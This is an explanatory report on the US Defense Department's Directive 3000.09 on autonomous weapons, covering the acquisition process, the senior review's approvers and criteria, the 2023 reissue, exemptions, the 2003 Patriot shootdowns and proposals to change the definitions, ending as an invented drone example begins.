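# Senior Review of Autonomous Weapons: How Military Approval Before Development and Fielding Works

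## How the US military buys a weapon, and where autonomy adds a review

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US military's policy on autonomous weapons, which it defines as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed it in November 2012, and the department reissued it on 25 January 2023. Its central requirement is a senior review. Three of the department's top officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before the department commits to engineering them for production, and three must approve them again before troops get them for operational use.

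The directive does not ban any type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office when the directive was reissued, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) makes the same point, contradicting news reports.

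The review adds to the ordinary purchasing rules rather than replacing them. The Department of Defense's reissued *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls its approvals "supplementary" to other requirements. A weapon that receives senior approval still needs funding, contracts and test results, as any other weapon does. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the 2023 text within 90 days.

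Since September 2025 the department has also used the name "Department of War", which the Congressional Research Service describes as a secondary designation under an executive order. The name appears in new internal rules, such as the Department of War's *DOW Issuances Program* (2026), and in officials' titles. The Warfighting Acquisition University's *Defense Acquisition Magazine January-February 2026* (2026), for example, names an Under Secretary of War for Acquisition and Sustainment. The directive and most of the rules it relies on use "Department of Defense", so it is simpler to use that name for every period.

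### From requirement to fielding

If the Army wanted a drone that circles over an area, finds enemy missile launchers with its own sensors and attacks them even after jamming has cut its radio link, it would have to establish that it needs the drone before anyone builds it. The department gets from a need to a weapon through three connected systems, according to an older guide by the Congressional Research Service. One identifies requirements, one allocates money, and one develops or buys the item. The requirements system is new. The old process, known as JCIDS, ended on 15 January 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* maintained by DAU, the department's school for purchasing staff.

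Once its requirement is validated, the drone enters the stages that the Department of Defense's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020) sets out for large purchases. The heaviest procedure applies to "major defense acquisition programs", which the department expects to cost more than $525 million in research, development and testing, or more than $3.065 billion in procurement, in 2020 dollars. One official, the milestone decision authority, decides at each decision point whether a programme moves on. Boards and staff advise this official, who is the "sole and final decision authority".

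Analysts first compare the drone with other ways of destroying launchers. If they favour the drone, a decision called Milestone A starts a phase of technology maturation and risk reduction. Several companies usually compete in this phase by demonstrating the riskiest technologies, which for this drone would surely include the target-recognition software. Engineers then produce a preliminary design, and a preliminary design review confirms that they have assigned the required performance to particular parts of the system. DAU's *Technology Maturity and Risk Reduction (TMRR) Phase*, a guide for programme staff, notes that policy does not require a complete prototype at this point. The drone may therefore exist only as components, software and drawings when officials make the largest decision about it.

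That decision is Milestone B, which opens engineering and manufacturing development and commits Department of Defense money to the contracts for that phase. The department requires a programme to show by then that it has reduced its risks enough to justify the commitment. Its open-ended list of risks covers technology, threat projections, security, engineering, integration, manufacturing, sustainment and cost, but has no separate entry for a weapon that picks the wrong target. In major programmes, the first review added for autonomy takes place before the Milestone B decision, when three officials examine the design, including how far it lets people exercise judgment over the use of force.

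After Milestone B, engineers finish the detailed design and build test articles. Developmental testing shows the programme manager whether the design meets the contract and performs as the requirement specifies. In operational testing, independent testers find out whether military units can fight with the weapon under realistic conditions. Some operational testing starts early, but the main test follows Milestone C, the decision that allows low-rate production. Before a major programme can go beyond low-rate production, the department's operational test director must report whether the weapon is effective, suitable and survivable. Because each ship or spacecraft costs so much, the department may combine Milestones B and C, test the first one built and then put it into service.

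Fielding, which requires the second senior approval, has no lettered milestone of its own. In the 2023 text, the Department of Defense defines it as making a weapon available for operational use, or placing it into that use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. Units can receive their first weapons before the service declares "initial operational capability", which is when a unit has the equipment and training to carry out its mission. The approval must come before those first deliveries.

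The full sequence is slow. Major programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, Congress's audit office. The department has six purchasing routes, or "pathways", and a drone like the imaginary one could well take a faster route. The "middle tier", for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding, has a five-year target, and urgent purchases have less than two years. Neither route has a Milestone B, so for programmes other than the major ones, the 2023 text defines formal development as starting after the preliminary design review at the end of technology maturation. The fielding approval applies on every route.

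That starting point can be hard to identify. GAO found that 18 of 40 programmes that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies at entry. A programme that is still maturing its technology while it builds prototypes for the field may have no clear division between the two phases, and so no obvious date for the first approval.

The approval requirement does not apply to work done before formal development. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, which Breaking Defense describes as laboratory work, pre-prototypes and field experiments. At that time, even the most advanced autonomous projects, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still at that stage.

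### The offices involved

Seven offices are relevant to the senior review. Four of them approve weapons, three at each stage. The table is based on the duties the Department of Defense assigned in 2023 and on its purchasing rules.

| Office | Ordinary work | Part in the senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary of Defense for Policy | Oversees policy on developing and using autonomous weapons; approves the department's position on selling them abroad | Receives requests; approves before formal development and before fielding |
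| Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering | Oversees research priorities and developmental testing | Approves before formal development |
| Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment | Supervises purchasing, from design and production to maintenance | Approves before fielding |
| Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Deputy to the Chairman, who assesses military requirements and develops joint doctrine | Approves before formal development and before fielding |
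| General Counsel | Provides guidance on significant legal issues | Coordinates on the legality of each weapon; no approval vote |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Oversees standards for realistic testing; approves operational test plans for major programmes | Advises through the working group; no approval vote |
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer | Monitors and evaluates AI in weapons; issues guidance on testing it | Advises through the working group; no approval vote |

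The approvers are civilian under secretaries, except for the Vice Chairman, who is a serving officer. The working group in the table is the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a staff body under the policy office. Its members prepare the papers that the senior officials base their decisions on, and they advise the services on whether a weapon needs the review.

The under secretary for acquisition may both decide on a weapon's production and approve its fielding under the directive, because this official is also the Defense Acquisition Executive and, as such, the milestone decision authority for some of the largest programmes. A milestone decision depends on whether the programme is ready and worth the money, while fielding approval depends on whether the weapon and the people using it meet the directive's conditions.

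The organisation that buys weapons under these officials is changing. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 introduced portfolio acquisition executives, who have authority to direct programmes, move money and adjust a weapon's features quickly. The U.S. Air Force gave its own acquisition executives that title in July 2026. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that same month that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. The 2023 directive mentions none of these posts, and its approvals depend on what a weapon does and what stage it has reached, whoever manages the programme.

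### The 2012 directive and the 2023 reissue

The directive's original aim, stated in 2012, was to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. That November, the Federation of American Scientists reported the directive's release and reproduced the department's list of possible causes, which included human error, breakdowns in the interaction between people and machines, lost communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks. Patriot air-defence launchers had already fired in error in 2003, as Breaking Defense recalled.

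In *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, compared it line by line with the later version. Scharre writes that the 2012 version did not make clear how to start a review or even where to ask whether a weapon needed one. It did not define "formal development" or "fielding", the two events that required approval. No step in the purchasing process required a programme to check whether the directive applied, so a weapon could in principle have passed every milestone without anyone doing so.

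Most of the 2023 additions fix problems in that process. The reissued directive defined formal development and fielding, created the working group and named an office to receive requests. It also told the acquisition under secretary to make programmes document any finding that a weapon does not need senior approval, once before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre likens this to creating a box to check. The reissue also changed who gives approval. In 2012 the same three officials, including the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, gave both approvals. The department split that under secretary's post in 2018, so the research under secretary now takes part in the approval before development and the acquisition under secretary in the approval before fielding.

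Horowitz called the result "not a major policy change" and attributed its timing to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. The provisions that stayed the same support his description. They include the core definition of an autonomous weapon, the two-stage approval and the requirement that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre thinks a change to that phrase would have been very significant, because US diplomats had built their position at the United Nations around it. Garamone (2023) reported for the department's own news service, in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that commanders and operators must still use these weapons with appropriate care and within the law of war.

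Some of the new wording is stricter. The 2012 text required limits only on how long an engagement could last, while the 2023 text adds geographic limits. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and space. An approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially enough to fall outside what the officials approved. Weapons that use AI must also comply with the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI. After fielding a weapon, the military must keep monitoring it and its surroundings for changes that could cause failures.

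The 2023 text loosens other wording. Testing and training now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, where they once had to "ensure" it. It now defines minimising failure as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still accomplishing the mission. Any one of the senior officials can now ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review in cases of urgent military need, whereas the 2012 text called for a joint request.

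Most outside observers thought the reissue would make it easier to develop and field autonomous weapons. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that it gave project managers a green light, since they could now see what criteria they had to satisfy. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said it was "not a policy of self-restraint". On the text alone, they are right that clearer instructions make approval easier to seek, though they also make the requirement harder for a programme to overlook.

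The reissue also widened the exemptions for defensive weapons that work under an operator's supervision. In 2012, such a weapon was exempt from senior review only if people were stationed alongside it and could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Under the 2023 text, it can also be exempt if it defends a base from another location over a network, or if it protects an uncrewed vehicle.

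## Which weapons need senior approval

Whether a weapon needs senior approval depends mostly on who chooses its targets, a person or the weapon itself. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department based its definitions mainly on the operator's role, so the sophistication of the technology matters much less. A missile that steers itself for hundreds of miles can be exempt if a person chose its target, while a drone designed in the early 1990s would need the review because it chooses its own.

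### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator, who is always a person. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, which means they are designed so that an operator can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon malfunctions. The operator does not have to approve the attack first. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

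People outside the department usually call semi-autonomous weapons "human in the loop", supervised ones "human on the loop" and the rest "human out of the loop". The directive does not use those phrases, and they have misled even officers who work under it. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who oversaw requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required a human to authorise each engagement at some point. Gregory Allen replied in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) that no such rule existed. The policy even exempted from senior review some of the counter-drone uses that Pelini thought it banned.

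The directive defines target selection as the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". A semi-autonomous weapon may do almost everything else by itself, including finding, tracking and identifying potential targets, alerting the operator to them, ranking the ones the operator has selected, timing the shot and steering itself to the target. Autonomy in flight alone does not affect how the directive classifies a weapon. The directive would treat Allen's example, a hypersonic missile that uses AI to improve its flight path, like any other missile aimed at a target a person chose.

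An operator can select a specific target group without picking out each member. The term means a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft. A general class of target, such as a particular model of tank, does not qualify. An operator who picks the six tanks parked beside a certain bridge has selected a target group, but one who sends a weapon to attack any tank of a given model in the valley has not. The department added this definition in 2023. Scharre considers it the most significant clarification in the reissue, because the undefined phrase had caused considerable confusion about how much a semi-autonomous weapon could do.

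The definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons overlap in one case. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets, but semi-autonomous if the department *intends* it to engage only targets an operator has selected. A weapon therefore meets both definitions if it can select targets but nobody plans to use that ability. The 2023 text partly fixes this by requiring review of any weapon that has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. However, it still exempts semi-autonomous weapons unless they have a mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously.

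Commanders must get specific approval before they use an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption, or modify it to operate that way.

### What the directive leaves out

Some military technology never reaches the question of senior review because the directive does not apply to it. The exclusions are:

- cyber capabilities
- unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone that carries no weapons
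- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The final item was not in the Department of Defense's 2012 list. Some of the other items exclude weapons that might otherwise fit the definition. A mine, for instance, goes off with no operator involved, and if mines were not excluded, lawyers could argue about whether a mine selects its target.

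The directive also binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in armed drone operations, and that no government-wide policy governs autonomous weapons in policing or border control.

Unlike excluded weapons, exempt weapons are still subject to the directive's rules on design, testing and training, including the requirement for human judgment over the use of force. However, they go through the ordinary approval process instead of the senior review. There are four exemptions.

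| Exempt weapon | Targets the exemption covers | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Targets that an operator has selected, including people | It has no mode in which the department intends it to work autonomously |
| Operator-supervised weapon that defends a base with personnel, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people aboard | Objects only | It provides local defence against attacks that leave little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers |
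| Operator-supervised weapon that defends an uncrewed vehicle or vessel | Objects only | The vehicle or vessel is on an operational deployment |
| Autonomous weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack | Objects only | It complies with the department's policy on non-lethal weapons |

The restriction to objects comes from the word "materiel", the military's term for equipment. The 2012 text set the same limit on defensive weapons by ruling out "selecting humans as targets". An autonomous weapon meant to attack people is therefore never exempt, even if an operator supervises it and it only defends a base. But an exempt weapon can still kill people, because the restriction applies only to what it targets. Scharre lists aircraft and vehicles among the objects a supervised weapon may target, and both often have people inside.

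The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is looser than the one for crewed ships and bases because, as Scharre noticed, it does not require the weapon to be intercepting a time-critical or saturation attack. A robot vehicle could carry a supervised gun to protect itself from enemy equipment without senior approval of the combination. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed version of Spot, the four-legged robot. The text does not define how far "defending" such a vehicle extends, for example whether the gun could fire at an enemy vehicle that had come into range but had not attacked.

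### Using the flow chart

The 2023 directive includes a flow chart with four yes-or-no questions for deciding whether a proposed weapon, or a modification of an existing one, needs the review. One is whether an earlier senior approval already covers the weapon or the department intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. The other three correspond to the remaining exemptions in the table. If any answer is yes, the weapon proceeds under ordinary purchasing rules. Otherwise, it goes to the senior officials, and if they refuse approval, the chart ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system."

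The US Navy's Aegis combat system, which defends ships against missiles, has several modes with different levels of autonomy. In one mode, it selects and shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an operator's approval. It is not semi-autonomous in that mode, because the software chooses the targets. But it defends a crewed ship against a fast attack and targets objects rather than people, so it needs no senior review if an operator can stop it. A battery that protects a base is exempt on the same grounds. If the Navy put the system on an uncrewed ship, it would qualify under the exemption for uncrewed vessels. A gun on the base's perimeter that automatically fired at intruders would need senior review, because its targets are people and the answer to all four questions would be no.

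A fire-and-forget missile is simpler to classify. An operator picks out a tank and launches the missile, which guides itself to the target. This use is semi-autonomous, so the answer to the chart's first question is yes. Some missiles switch on their seekers only after launch, when the tank may have moved. The directive still calls them semi-autonomous if the unit's tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the target the operator chose. The classification therefore depends partly on how troops use the missile. Firing the same missile into a wood because tanks might be there would be autonomous use, since no operator would have selected a target.

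Loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harpy work this way. The Harpy circles over an area for up to nine hours until it detects a signal that matches its library of enemy radars, then attacks the source. Allen reports that the manufacturer openly describes it as an autonomous weapon, although it needs no machine learning. The people who launch it choose the area and the types of radar, but a type of radar is a class of target, so the Harpy is not semi-autonomous. It also does not defend anything in the way the exemptions require, and it destroys what it hits. A US equivalent would therefore meet none of the four exemptions and would need the review. The same is true of a munition that searched for a particular model of tank, and of the imaginary Army drone that hunts missile launchers. A drone that found the same radars as the Harpy but only jammed them could be exempt, even with no operator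 supervising it.

If a drone continues after losing its radio link, the need for senior approval depends on whether it then selects its own targets. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a US-made loitering munition, could keep pursuing a selected target after the connection failed, according to Noah Tan in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). The weapon was semi-autonomous because an operator had already selected the target. By Tan's account, the drones in Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields worked in a similar way. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could carry on after losing their signal. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U drone reportedly selects targets itself where jamming prevents radio control. A US weapon designed to do that in an attack would need senior approval.

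The 2012 text explicitly required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they could not select new targets after communications failed. The 2023 text has no such rule. Its definitions lead to the same result when the department plans for a drone to choose new targets on its own, because the drone then has an autonomous mode. They are less clear about a drone whose software could choose new targets although nobody intends it to, a design that the 2012 rule prohibited but the 2023 exemption arguably allows.

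Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones raise the same issue even when the radio link is intact. Tan writes that they can recognise and track targets, coordinate in groups and carry out a complete mission, and that the company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop". But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. If the US military intends to use the drones only that way, the answer to the first question is yes, so they are exempt.

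If the drones were later allowed to attack without the operator's consent, they would need review. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, emphasises that adding autonomous functions to an existing weapon triggers the review, however long the weapon has been in service. Weapons whose software already includes such functions are harder to classify. If a setting disables the functions, or only an order forbids their use, the department has to decide whether the weapon has an autonomous mode, and outsiders can rarely check its decision. DefenseScoop, in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), found the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. Whether programmes deliberately design weapons to stay exempt is a separate question that depends on evidence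 about their choices.

Software that recommends targets needs no senior approval as long as a person selects the target. This applies to tools such as the Maven Smart System, which the department uses for intelligence and targeting. If officials decide that Maven is not a weapon system, the directive does not apply. If they treat it as part of one, "cuing potential targets to operators" is among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. If the software passed its choices directly to armed drones and no person confirmed them, the software and drones together would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, and an attack with them would not fit any of the exemptions.

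### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The exemption for supervised defences rests on the assumption that an operator can stop a mistake. The record of the Army's Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq is a good test of that assumption, although it predates the directive by nine years. Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. John Hawley, a psychologist who began working with Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote for the think tank CNAS in 2017 that it was one of the first US tactical systems to use "lethal autonomy" in combat.

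In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The Patriot crew therefore believed they were under attack. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules of engagement and that the failure of the Tornado's friend-or-foe identification equipment contributed to the accident.

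The software's criteria also contributed. According to a copy of the ministry's findings in the forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was "very broad" because it was based on the many models available worldwide. The Tornado met that definition when it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the narrower threat from Iraq.

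FlightGlobal reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", meaning that it was working by itself because vital parts of its communications equipment were still in transit. The term did not mean that the launcher fired without its crew. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the US investigation concluded that the crew followed existing procedures when it fired.

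Patriot also shot down an American fighter during the war, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In another incident, a Patriot wrongly tracked a US jet, and the pilot responded by bombing a radar. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that Patriots appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements and called that rate unacceptable. The figure is consistent with two friendly aircraft and nine missiles, or two of 11 engagements.

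Today's exemption would very probably cover a Patriot battery in the same position. It was defending a military site against what looked like a fast attack, its operators were present, and the apparent target was an object. If the crew approved the shot, the engagement was closer to semi-autonomous use, which is also exempt. Supervision did not help because the operators had little independent information with which to question the computer's classification. Their training may have made this worse. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quoted an Army briefing which found that officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills needed to track aircraft "have atrophied". According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and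 that troops should have had a larger role in choosing targets.

Supporters of the exemption have a reasonable case. Allen notes that dozens of militaries already use missile defences of this kind and that their use is broadly accepted. Crews also have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile. This time pressure explains why the weapon needs a fast mode, but it is a weaker reason to exempt the weapon from a review that takes place long before anyone fires it.

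Senior approval might not have prevented the deaths. The Defense Science Board found that the underlying problem was "not exactly a surprise", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, and was puzzled that a robust fix had never attracted enough support. Requiring approval from three more officials might not have created that support. The shootdowns are stronger evidence for stricter conditions on the exemption, such as requiring operators to have a source of identification separate from the weapon's own software. The 2023 reissue instead broadened the exemption to include defences that operators supervise over a network. Distant operators depend even more on the kind of communications that the battery in Kuwait lacked.

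### Proposals to change the definitions

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 reopened the question of where to draw these lines. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the update would prevent friendly fire. His question covered autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, as well as "targeting recommendations" from AI software, which senior review does not normally cover.

Tan wants to keep the existing categories and clarify the boundaries between them. In one of Tan's examples, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The mission began as semi-autonomous because the formation was a specific target group. Tan finds it unclear whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and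 whether the commander would be responsible if the drones attacked unlawfully.

The 2023 text suggests that if the drones had tracked each tank continuously, they would still be attacking what the operator selected, but if they could only recognise tanks in general, they would be attacking a class of target, which is autonomous use. However, the text sets no limit on the time between selection and attack, and no standard for how reliably a weapon must distinguish the selected tanks from others. A few worked examples in official guidance could settle both points without changing the definition.

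Tan is also concerned about "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for AI systems that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. The weapon may be only one part of a network, and the important decisions may happen elsewhere in it. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, writing for the think tank CSIS in 2026, propose a much broader change to deal with this. They would define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator, whether the agent is inside a munition or is software that directs munitions.

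Bondar and Mande start from the existing definition, which describes a function, not a physical object. In practice, they write, people still apply it to the drone or missile that does the damage, even though the software that directs the drone may soon choose the target. They point to Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80% of strike missions and a battlefield management system called Delta combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors. They want the US military to build such systems faster, with an assurance process that covers the software where the decision to strike takes place.

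The proposal would at first change the senior review less than it appears to, because software that only recommends targets would remain semi-autonomous while a person still chose among its recommendations. The effect would grow as people stopped confirming individual targets. The wording could also become too broad. Bondar and Mande suggest covering any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which, read literally, might include software that schedules fuel deliveries.

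Frequent updates would also complicate review. Allen warned in 2022 that if every retraining of a machine-learning model required a new senior review, an already formidable process could become insurmountable. The 2023 text avoids this by requiring new approval only for substantial changes. Someone would still have to decide whether a change is substantial far more often for targeting software that serves many weapons and changes every few weeks than for a missile.

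The argument for keeping the definitions is that most of the confusion has come from people misunderstanding them. Allen opposed a broad rewrite in 2022 for this reason, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, had also seen no need for one. Because the definitions are based on who selects the target, they do not become obsolete when the technology changes, and they cover the Harpy's radar library and a modern neural network equally well. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that one aim of the 2023 reissue was to clarify the language so that people inside and outside the Pentagon understood it the same way.

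That argument is convincing for individual munitions, and the existing wording can also cover some newer systems. Because an operator must be a person, an AI agent that picks a target for a drone cannot count as the drone's operator. If no person selects the target, the drone and the agent together are an autonomous weapon. In practice, though, the armed services submit weapons for approval one programme at a time. When one programme buys the drone and another buys the software, each can truthfully say that its own product needs no senior review.

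## What the two approvals require and how a request moves

A service that accepts that its weapon needs senior approval must request it twice, once before development and again before fielding. Each request requires different evidence and goes to a slightly different group of officials. The rules are in the 2023 directive. The deadline for updating the directive passed in early September 2026 with no reported reissue. CSIS notes that the memorandum that set the deadline also requires a yearly review of the directive.

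### Who asks and who signs

The head of the organisation that wants a weapon must submit it for review. The Department of Defense lists these heads as the secretaries of the military departments, the commander of US Special Operations Command, and the directors of defence agencies and field activities. They must also screen weapons before submitting them, and may support only those that are technically feasible, lawful and consistent with the directive's standards.

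Most of the commanders who would fight with the weapon are not on the 2023 list of officials who must request the approvals. They can report a need through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but a service or agency has to submit the weapon. Special Operations Command is an exception because it buys some of its own equipment. The Pentagon is now planning another command that may also buy its own. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials were to discuss "acquisition and service-like authorities" for it with Congress by the end of December 2026. If Congress does not legislate, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers. The directive applies to every combatant command, so any weapon the new command bought would still need both approvals. But the 2023 list does not require its commander to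 request them.

Requests go to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, for the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, the post Horowitz held in 2023. Three officials decide each request, and any one of them can stop a weapon by refusing approval. The policy under secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research before formal development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The directive sets no deadline for their decision and no procedure for resolving a disagreement.

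The third official may change because the two under secretaries have different duties, though the directive does not give a reason. The research under secretary oversees standards for developmental testing and the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy. That expertise is most useful while engineers can still change the design cheaply. The acquisition under secretary's responsibilities, which include production and maintenance, matter more when the weapon is about to go to units.

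One drawback of this arrangement is that the research under secretary, who also evaluates developmental tests for the risk of failure, does not sign the second approval, when the results are available. Many of those tests take place after formal development begins, so they are still only planned when this official signs the first approval. The two officials who decide both times provide continuity, but neither is responsible for testing.

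### From plans to results

The officials must verify seven things before formal development and seven before fielding. Five subjects appear on both lists.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment over force | The design includes what commanders and operators need to exercise appropriate judgment | Equipment, doctrine, tactics and training have demonstrably allowed them to exercise it and to follow the law of war and other rules |
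| Limits on time and area | The design keeps engagements within limits that match commanders' and operators' intentions; otherwise the weapon stops or asks an operator | No separate condition |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon take account of it | No separate condition |
| Safety, tampering and cyber attack | The design minimises the probability and consequences of failures | The protections are in place, along with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
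| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Training and doctrine | No separate condition | Operators and commanders have adequate material and use it to understand the weapon's limitations |
| Controls and displays | No separate condition | Trained operators can readily understand them, see the weapon's status, and switch functions on and off |
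| AI, if the weapon uses it | Plans exist for following the department's AI principles and strategy | Use of the AI will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

Before formal development, the officials mostly judge a design and a set of plans. Before fielding, they need evidence that people have built the protections, trained with the weapon and tested it. The AI condition is an exception because, even at fielding, it concerns how the military will use the weapon.

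The testing condition has no pass mark. Tests must "assess" the weapon's reliability and effectiveness in a way consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. A weapon with a small warhead for use over open sea could therefore need less evidence than one with a large warhead for use near villages. This is sensible, since a single error rate could hardly suit both. It also lets the officials approve a weapon with mediocre test results if they consider the risk acceptable.

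The fielding list surprisingly omits two subjects that the officials review before formal development. Before development, they verify that the design keeps the weapon within its limits of time and area, but no separate condition requires them to verify before fielding that it stayed within those limits in tests. The fielding list also has no separate condition on risks to people and objects that are not targets. The department may expect the other conditions to cover both subjects, though a careful official would still ask about them. Its general policy requires testing to provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will respect its limits, and the legal review should deal with risks to civilians.

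The omission matters more for a weapon that the department buys ready-made. The directive requires both approvals if the department will develop a weapon and then field it. On a literal reading, a finished foreign drone would need only the fielding approval, and no senior official would have to verify those two subjects separately.

### The working group

The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group prepares these decisions. Horowitz told Breaking Defense in January 2023 that the group's job was to gather the information senior leaders needed, "to essentially put the paper package together", and that senior officials were still "ultimately making the call". The article was therefore imprecise when it described the senior review as taking "the form of" the working group.

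The policy under secretary appoints the group's chair and approves its charter. The other members represent the under secretaries for acquisition and research, the General Counsel, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Chairman's representatives come from four parts of the Joint Staff: strategy, communications and cyber, force structure and resources, and the Chairman's legal counsel. All members must be federal employees or active-duty service members. The services that submit weapons have no seats of their own.

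A service can ask the group whether a weapon needs senior approval and what problems a review might raise. Asking early could save a programme trouble, since a missing control is easier to add during design than after a drone is built. But the group's advice is not binding, and the directive provides for it only on request. It does not give the group the power to make a service submit a weapon for advice.

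The group's two roles could also conflict. Its members may spend months helping a service fix the weaknesses in its case and then help the senior officials judge that case. This help should improve applications, but the members may find it harder to say that a weapon is still not good enough.

Two of the offices represented in the group have changed since 2023. In August 2025 the Deputy Secretary of Defense made the AI officer report to the research under secretary, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Re-alignment to USD(R&E) Accelerates AI Transformation at DoD* (2025). The group's AI and research members now answer to the same official, who is also one of the approvers before formal development. Hegseth also ordered the operational testing office reduced to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Defense News' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's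 testing office in half, appoints new leader* quoted him as saying that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" there. The cut leaves fewer people to examine test data on autonomous weapons, although its effect on any particular review is unknown.

### An invented drone goes through both approvals

The directive lists what the officials must verify but does not specify what an approval package must contain. All details and numbers in the following example are invented.

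The Army wants a drone that searches a bounded area for armoured vehicles. A commander draws an eight-by-five-kilometre rectangle on a map. The drone flies there, searches for up to 30 minutes with daylight and infrared cameras, and attacks any vehicle it recognises as one of six types of enemy tank or troop carrier. It has a radio, but it must also work when the enemy jams the signal.

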